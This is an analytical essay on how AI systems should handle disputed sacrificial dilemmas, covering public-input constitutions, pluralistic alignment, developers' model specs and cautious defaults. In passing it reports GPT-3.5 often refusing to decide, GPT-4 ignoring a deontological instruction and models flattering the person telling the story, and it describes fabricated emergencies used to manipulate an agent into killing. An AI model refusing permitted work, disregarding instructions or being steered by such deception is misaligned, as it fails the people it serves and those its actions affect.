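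Human rights law settles some sacrificial dilemmas. The UN Convention against Torture bans torture without exception, even in war or a public emergency. It therefore forbids torturing an innocent person to find a bomb, which is one of the cases on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. An AI system that followed the convention would have a clear rule that applies however many lives are at stake.

The right to life gives no such clear answer in Switch, because all six people on the tracks have it. Germany's constitutional court has held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, but a court elsewhere could recognise the same right and put more weight on the state's duty to protect the five. Countries can therefore agree on the wording of the right and still disagree about whether to pull the lever.

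### Collective Constitutional AI

Developers can also ask the public to write the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. The researchers trained what they believe was the first language model based on principles from a public process. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model uses written principles to compare responses, and its judgments replace some of the human ratings used in training.

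The 1,002 participants were American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The team could not match them by race, and it excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements and removed duplicates and unusable suggestions, which left 275 statements and 38,252 votes.

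To decide which statements to keep, the team used software to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. It then gave each statement a consensus score:

Consensus score = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

A statement's score was the product of the shares of the two groups that agreed with it, and the effective cut-off was 0.723. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other, and 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller agree with a statement. Overall agreement is 83%, but the score is 0.57, so the statement fails. A statement with 88% agreement in each group scores 0.77 and passes. Because neither share can exceed 1, a statement needs at least 72.3% support in each group to pass.

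*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, because either group could block a principle. But people who disagreed with most of their own group could not, and neither could groups too small for the software to identify.

The final constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. However, its answers were slightly less representative of American opinion across the political spectrum, probably because it declined political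 questions more often.

The process was much less successful on conflicts like those in sacrificial dilemmas. One proposed statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the team left both out. The public constitution does include a principle that the model should prefer the response with the lowest risk of hurting anyone, whether by acting or by failing to act. In Switch, pulling the lever harms one person and leaving it alone allows harm to five, so the principle counts against both choices. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

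The same consensus rule would not settle Switch internationally. If Germany and China were the two groups and the Moral Machine's percentages were votes, permission to divert the trolley would score 0.82 × 0.58 = 0.48. A prohibition, supported by everyone else, would score 0.18 × 0.42 = 0.08, so neither option would pass.

The experiment had a small effect on deployed models. The model trained on public input was not a product, but Anthropic later used the research to add a principle on disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Adding a principle doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure this, and according to *C3AI* (2025), researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any specific principle.

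### Public input from more countries

In a later OpenAI exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts where the best response was debatable. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices, in their native language if they wished.

The sample was international but far from representative of the world. Participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

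OpenAI compared the participants' rankings with those of a model it had told to apply its Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time, with most of the disagreement over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is weaker evidence of public approval than it sounds. If it counts pairs of responses, random rankings would agree 50% of the time. Participants had not read the Model Spec, and OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, which may have influenced how it applied the document.

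Public input led OpenAI to change the Model Spec, which guides its deployed models. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included the guidelines on political content. But OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt, and the company didn't check the final wording with participants or report whether its models behaved differently afterwards. The company focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. Participants also judged responses without weighing one principle against another, so they didn't face the kind of choice that makes Switch difficult.

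Anthropic has since reached many more people, but with different questions. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked people in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and fears. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says the team behind the interviews uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour. But the participants were all existing Claude users, and they weren't voting on rules.

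Anthropic has also begun talks with people from different traditions, including religious ones, and hopes the talks will inform Claude's constitution. Such talks can reveal objections that a survey would miss, but the version of a religion the company hears depends on which religious thinkers it chooses to consult. Fortune reports an anthropologist's warning that using religion to teach AI morality can favour some traditions and distort others.

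None of these exercises had participants debate before deciding. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, in which participants would do so. It would consider how fast AI should develop, but a similar assembly could consider whether some people may be sacrificed to save others. Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make local assemblies and global deliberation central to international AI governance.

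Small countries would often have no members in any such assembly. If 1,000 members were chosen at random from the whole world, about 40 would be American, but a country as small as Estonia would have a member in only about one assembly in six. Reserving seats for small countries would solve that, but it would again raise the question of whether to give equal weight to countries or to people.

### How the approaches compare

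| Approach | Legitimacy | Feasibility | Protection of minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting answers | Gives everyone surveyed a say, but someone must choose the weights | Fairly easy once good surveys exist | Weak, unless the voting rule includes safeguards |
| Overlapping consensus | Strong where the agreement is real | Easy in extreme cases, but often gives no answer | Strong, because a sizeable group can block a rule |
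| Human rights | Rests on treaties that states have accepted | Texts already exist, but courts interpret them differently | Strong for rights that allow no exceptions |
| Public deliberation | Strong if those affected take part and the result is binding | Slow and expensive, and so far untested worldwide on sacrifice | Depends on who takes part and how they decide |

Giving minorities a veto can lead to more deaths in sacrificial dilemmas. If no rule about Switch gets enough support, the machine still needs a default, and if that default is inaction, five people die. The veto protects the one person on the side track and anyone who objects to killing, but not the five. A process that requires near-unanimity should therefore also specify what happens when people can't agree.

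The approaches can be combined. Human rights could set limits that no vote may cross, such as the ban on torture. An assembly could then decide what to permit within those limits, using weights and a voting method announced beforehand. This would be fairer than a global average, because people would know the rules before they knew who would win, and minorities would keep their most important protections.

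Even if an assembly agreed on a rule, the rule would apply to every AI system only if governments required it or all developers adopted it. In the exercises so far, OpenAI and Anthropic each chose the participants and the questions, and decided what to do with the answers. Another developer could ignore the results, or run its own consultation and reach a different standard.

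## What should a deployed system do when its users disagree about sacrifice?

A system that only talks with its users can help them without settling their disagreement about sacrifice. But a person who must act on its advice has to choose one option, and so does a system that acts by itself. A sensible policy therefore depends on whether the system is answering a moral question, advising a person who must decide, or carrying out the decision.

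### A student, a doctor and a triage tool

Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether doctors may take a ventilator from one patient to save two others who would use it in turn. No patient's treatment depends on the reply, and a student who gets a one-sided answer can ask again, read a book or argue with a teacher. The main thing at risk is the student's own thinking, so a good response explains the competing arguments and the facts they depend on. It can also give an opinion if the student wants one.

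A doctor who asks the same question during a night shift needs a different answer. The patient on the ventilator would bear the harm and has no part in the conversation, and the doctor may not have time to read about moral theories. The system would help more by giving the hospital's policy, the law and the name of whoever can authorise the decision. It could also ask a question that might remove the dilemma, such as whether a nearby hospital has a spare ventilator. The doctor can still reject a bad recommendation, but may be too tired or too used to trusting the tool to notice one.

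A triage tool that reassigns ventilators by itself removes even that safeguard. It also can't present all sides and leave the choice open, as a system can for the student, because the first patient would then keep the machine and the other two would die. Engel and colleagues similarly argue that an adviser that abstains at least alerts the human decision-maker that the case is hard, but a tool that often fails to decide is no use to someone who has delegated the decision to it.

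A preference for reversible actions is of limited help here, because death is permanent whichever patient dies. Sometimes, though, a system can keep the choice open for longer. In its essay on the Model Spec, OpenAI says models should balance a preference for reversible actions against finishing the task quickly and effectively. If the two waiting patients can safely wait an hour, the tool should use that hour to reach a doctor. If they can't, delaying the decision could kill them.

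Sending scarce medicine abroad is different again. A government can ship part of its stock, see what happens and change the plan next month. But a program that manages the stock has no neutral option, because doing nothing keeps the medicine at home, which is what one side of the dispute wants.

### Three designs for representing disagreement

Researchers have proposed several ways to build disagreement into a system. The most widely used classification comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. Pluralistic alignment means designing systems to represent or serve a range of human values instead of a single set, and the paper defines three forms of it:

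- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective it is given, such as a philosophical theory, a value or a culture.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

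The third definition amounts to an equation. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and a population *g*:

Probability that the model answers *y* to *x* ≈ share of *g* who answer *y* to *x*

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the right-hand side is only an estimate, because it comes from a sample of people.

The table shows how the designs would handle the ventilator case in an invented population where 60% of people would move the ventilator to save two others.

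| Design | What the doctor gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | The case for moving the machine, for leaving it and for drawing lots | No decision |
| Steerable | The answer that follows from a stated perspective, such as the hospital's policy | The model may only imitate the perspective |
| Distributional | "Move it" in 60 of 100 identical cases, "leave it" in 40 | Patients in the same position get different treatment |

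### Presenting the range

The Overton design suits the student best, but someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They suggest developers could poll people and set a minimum level of support.

The choice of minimum greatly affects which answers about sacrifice count as reasonable. In Footbridge, 66% of Moral Machine respondents in Vietnam and 32% in China would push the stranger. If an answer needs the support of a third of a country, pushing is reasonable in Vietnam but not in China, whereas if it needs a quarter, pushing is reasonable in both. In Switch, only 18% of German respondents would leave the lever alone, so a minimum of 20% would exclude that answer in Germany, even though many philosophers defend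 it and it is close to the position of the country's constitutional court.

A long list of answers can also make a weak position look as strong as the others. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that models were poor at this in 2024. Even an accurate list can influence the reader. In an experiment that Engel and colleagues cite, people found pulling the lever in Switch less permissible when they saw Footbridge alongside it. A chatbot that mentions Footbridge for completeness might therefore make users less willing to accept pulling the lever.

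Building such a model has become simpler. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a main model with several others that represented particular communities, then used another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several perspectives.

### Following a stated perspective

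Steering fits the hospital better, because the hospital chooses the perspective and can be held responsible for it. Engel and colleagues think democratically legitimate bodies, not the designers of language models, should decide whether the law follows popular opinion. On that view, a model used by a court or a hospital should apply the rules set by someone with authority, even if its developer would prefer other rules or the model would otherwise answer differently.

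Engel and colleagues tested whether three OpenAI models could do this. They gave the models 41 versions of the trolley problem and similar dilemmas, with instructions to decide on utilitarian grounds, on deontological grounds or by balancing the two. None of the models was fully reliable:

- GPT-3.5 responded to the instructions but often refused to decide.
- GPT-4 stayed utilitarian and largely ignored the instruction to decide on deontological grounds.
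- GPT-o3-mini followed the deontological instruction but wouldn't balance the two theories.

Newer models may do better, but a hospital can't assume so without testing them.

The test also has to check how the system reaches its answers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which studies how well models follow an organisation's own decision policy, found that in one domain models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched the policy. Suppose a hospital wants ventilators to go to the patients most likely to survive. A tool that preferred younger patients would often make the same choices. The fault would appear only in cases such as an otherwise healthy 70-year-old and a gravely ill 30-year-old needing the same ventilator, so testers should include such pairs.

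Broad labels can lead to stereotyping, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. A model told to answer "as a Catholic" might refuse to move the ventilator, on the assumption that Catholics oppose anything that leads to a patient's death. But someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect could approve, as in Switch. Developers also have to forbid some perspectives. A model that faithfully ranked patients by wealth or nationality at a user's request would be a terrible triage tool, even though it would be a good example of steerable pluralism.

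### Matching a population

The distributional design fails most clearly when a system has to act. In the ventilator case, one person dies if the tool moves the machine, and two die if it doesn't. Over 100 identical cases, a tool that always moved the machine would cause or allow 100 deaths, and one that always left it would allow 200. A tool that copied the 60–40 split would move it in 60 cases and leave it in 40, for a total of 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 deaths.

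Neither side has reason to be satisfied with that. People who favour moving the machine would see 40 unnecessary deaths, and people who think that taking it is wrongful killing would see 60 wrongful killings. The method gives each opinion a chance of being applied, rather than giving each patient a chance of the machine. This weakens any defence that compares it to a lottery, which many people consider a fair way to allocate something scarce. Matching the odds to a survey does not help a patient whose survival depends on the draw.

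The method would also act on ugly opinions in proportion to their popularity. If 5% of people wanted to give the machine to citizens before foreigners, the tool would do so in about five cases in 100. Sorensen and colleagues suggest first limiting the model to reasonable answers, which brings back the problem of deciding which answers are reasonable. They also accept that randomness is undesirable where developers need tight control over a model's behaviour.

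This design is meant mainly for simulating a population. A hospital could use such a model to predict how the public would react to a draft triage policy before consulting real people, provided the predictions were accurate for that population.

The three designs are compatible, so the same chatbot could give the student a range of answers and help the doctor apply the hospital's policy. But *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* argues that each design involves a separate claim that needs its own evidence. A chatbot that represents every side fairly in a classroom may still misapply a hospital's rules.

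### What developers' documents require

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a rewritten Model Spec based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. This seems to allow more opinions than the 2025 version, in which OpenAI told models that they should generally answer moral questions without taking a stance. A user who asks "Should I pull the lever?" has arguably asked the model to take a side.

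Under the new document, a model giving advice should neither obey users mechanically nor overrule them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment" for theirs. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and suggest more thought, but it must not treat its guess about the user's eventual decision as the decision.

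This is good guidance for someone about to send an angry email, one of the document's examples. It is less complete for the doctor, because respecting the doctor's choice doesn't protect the patient who would lose the ventilator. The value of care partly addresses this problem. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as including attention to the circumstances of those affected and respect for professional norms.

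In a March 2026 essay, OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's idea of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The policy also makes models that act safer in sacrificial cases, because a model that pursued humanity's benefit on its own could conclude that a particular killing served that goal.

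OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that its models should never be used to facilitate torture, among other grave harms, in any deployment, and Mowshowitz reports that these red lines are unchanged. Under this rule, OpenAI's models should not help anyone torture an innocent person to find a bomb.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Switch is one such difficult case, because "minimise harm" could mean saving the five or not killing the one. The new version also lets users explicitly override the rule about controlling side effects, which previously had the highest level of authority. Mowshowitz regrets this change.

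Anthropic's constitution relies more on character and judgment than on rules, and Mowshowitz thinks the contrast with OpenAI has grown. The constitution's few absolute prohibitions are still strictly deontological. They limit what Claude itself may do but don't require it to prevent others from doing the same things, so Claude must refuse to help with one mass-casualty attack even if helping would prevent two. Outside these prohibitions, Claude is supposed to give balanced information on contested questions and keep to norms that most people share, such as those against murder and torture. It is also supposed to treat a persuasive argument for breaking those norms as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

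In China, regulations that took effect in August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and respect social morality. They contain no rule about sacrificing some people to save others, so Chinese developers also have to choose their own default.

### Does a model's advice change people's minds?

These policies matter more if users adopt the views they read. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl tested this on 767 Americans. Each participant judged a trolley dilemma after reading a statement by ChatGPT that argued for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Participants tended to follow the statement, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% said it had not influenced them.

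ChatGPT's influence on users was a problem because it gave inconsistent advice when asked the same moral question repeatedly, so the argument a user saw depended partly on chance. Changing someone's mind isn't a fault in itself, since the person may have heard a good argument. Sorensen and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason for chatbots to present several judgments and encourage people to deliberate. But it measured immediate answers to one hypothetical case, so it can't show whether the change lasted or would affect a real decision.

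Later research has been much larger but mostly about politics. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models, and the conversations shifted people's opinions. Most of those models were set up to persuade, which a chatbot answering a moral question normally isn't. The results make it more plausible that talking with a model can change moral views, but they don't show how much ordinary advice about sacrifice changes them.

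### Could one system make moral views more uniform?

Even modest influence could make countries more alike if everyone consulted the same adviser. Suppose a chatbot always advises against pushing the stranger, and changes the minds of one in five people who would otherwise push. Support for pushing would fall from the Moral Machine figures of 66% in Vietnam and 32% in China to 53% and 26%, and the gap would shrink from 34 points to 27. After three rounds of advice with the same effect, support would be 34% and 16%, about 17 points apart.

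Now suppose that people consult many advisers, whose views are divided in the same proportions as local opinion, and that each adviser wins over a fifth of the people who consult it and disagree. In Vietnam, where 66% favour pushing and 34% oppose it, about 4.5 people in every hundred would switch from support to opposition (66 × 0.34 × 0.2), and about 4.5 would switch the other way (34 × 0.66 × 0.2). Overall support would stay at 66%. Uniformity therefore depends on how similar the advisers are as well as how persuasive they are. Having several AI companies may do little to prevent it if their models usually give the same verdict.

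Models could also narrow the reasons people consider, because models' answers appeal to a smaller range of values than people's do. Russo and colleagues found that this gap was wider where people disagreed more. People presumably want advice most in those cases, since, as Russo and colleagues note, they don't need help with obvious ones, such as whether stealing candy from a toddler is wrong.

Nine of the ten values that models mentioned most were also among people's ten most common. Models mainly left out less common considerations, such as inclusivity, communication and the welfare of children. A user could therefore find each response reasonable and never notice what was missing.

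A chatbot that agrees with everyone leaves supporters and opponents of a sacrifice more confident in the views they already had. Models often side with the person telling the story, so Russo and colleagues had to rewrite their dilemmas to reduce this bias. Under the new Model Spec, OpenAI's models should not tell people what they want to hear. That is a good rule, but a model that instead gives all its users the same verdict would make their views more uniform.

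Uniformity is a smaller worry for rules than for opinions. Patients with the same condition should generally get the same treatment, and a health authority can adopt one triage rule for all its hospitals and repeal it if it works badly. But Sorensen and colleagues cite research which found that unfairness increases when many decision-makers use the same algorithm. A patient who ranks low under one hospital's method might rank higher under another's, unless every hospital uses the same tool.

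### Should the default be caution?

A cautious default would forbid a system to harm someone for the sake of others unless a person with the authority to do so had approved it. One reason for caution is that the system may be wrong about the facts. Suppose that a sacrifice is certain to kill one person and has a probability *p* of saving *n* others who would otherwise die. Then:

Expected lives saved = *n* × *p* − 1

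This is positive whenever *p* is greater than 1/*n*. With five people in danger, the sacrifice saves lives on average if it has more than a 20% chance of working. With two, as in the ventilator case, it needs more than 50%. So for anyone who counts only lives, ordinary doubt isn't enough to justify inaction in Switch.

The risk of deception is a better reason. Real trolley emergencies are extremely rare, and anyone who knows that a system will kill one person to save five can make up an emergency to get it to kill someone. Suppose an AI agent receives 100 convincing reports, of which only ten are true. If it acts on them all, it kills 100 people and saves 50. The new Model Spec lists manipulation by third parties among its main risks. It also tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when the task looks like a test. A model that didn't follow this rule might kill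 a real person because it treated the emergency as a simulation.

This argument is much weaker in a hospital, where doctors have examined the patients and know how many ventilators they have. The case for caution there has to rest on authority and trust. Engel and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer a human judge to a machine even when they know the machine is more accurate. In the pandemic study of 22 countries, political leaders who endorsed instrumental harm lost trust, and hospital software that endorsed it might lose trust too.

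The main objection is that people also die when a system does nothing. In the Moral Machine survey, an average of 81% of people in 42 countries would have diverted the trolley, so a machine that never pulled the lever, in an effort to stay neutral, would go against most of them. Engel and colleagues discuss the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's description of a judge who responds to a moral dilemma by doing nothing or flipping a coin. They find this unappealing because the judge puts avoiding guilt ahead of the people whose lives are at stake.

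Courts have disagreed about such cases too. In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), an American court accepted that a person in immediate danger may sometimes kill an innocent person if they would otherwise die. In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), an English court refused to weigh one life against others. Doing nothing by default is closer to the English ruling, so a developer who builds that default into every copy of a system takes a position that some legal systems reject.

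The system's obligations may also depend on its role. According to Engel and colleagues, Judith Jarvis Thomson eventually concluded that a bystander must not divert the trolley but that its driver must. A chatbot that someone consults about a dilemma resembles the bystander, or someone even less involved. A program that a hospital has put in charge of its ventilators is more like the driver, so its inaction would not excuse a death.

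Caution is easier to defend when the sacrifice would use someone as a means to save others. Engel and colleagues describe a surgeon who could save five dying patients by cutting up a healthy patient, in for routine tests, for organs. Most people find this abhorrent, but a program that only counted deaths would recommend it. A default against instrumental harm would rule out both this and pushing the stranger in Footbridge, but it would override the 51% of Moral Machine respondents who, on average, accepted the push.

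The same ban would be unworkable if it covered all harm that is only a side effect, because hospitals and self-driving cars constantly shift risk from some people to others. The responsible authorities can instead set a rule for these cases in advance, publish it and let people challenge it. The system can then apply it. When no rule covers a case and there is time, the system should hand the decision to a person with the authority to make it. If there is no time for that, a cautious system would let the five die. Developers who choose that default should disclose it, because the people on the main track have as much at stake in the rule as the person on the side track.
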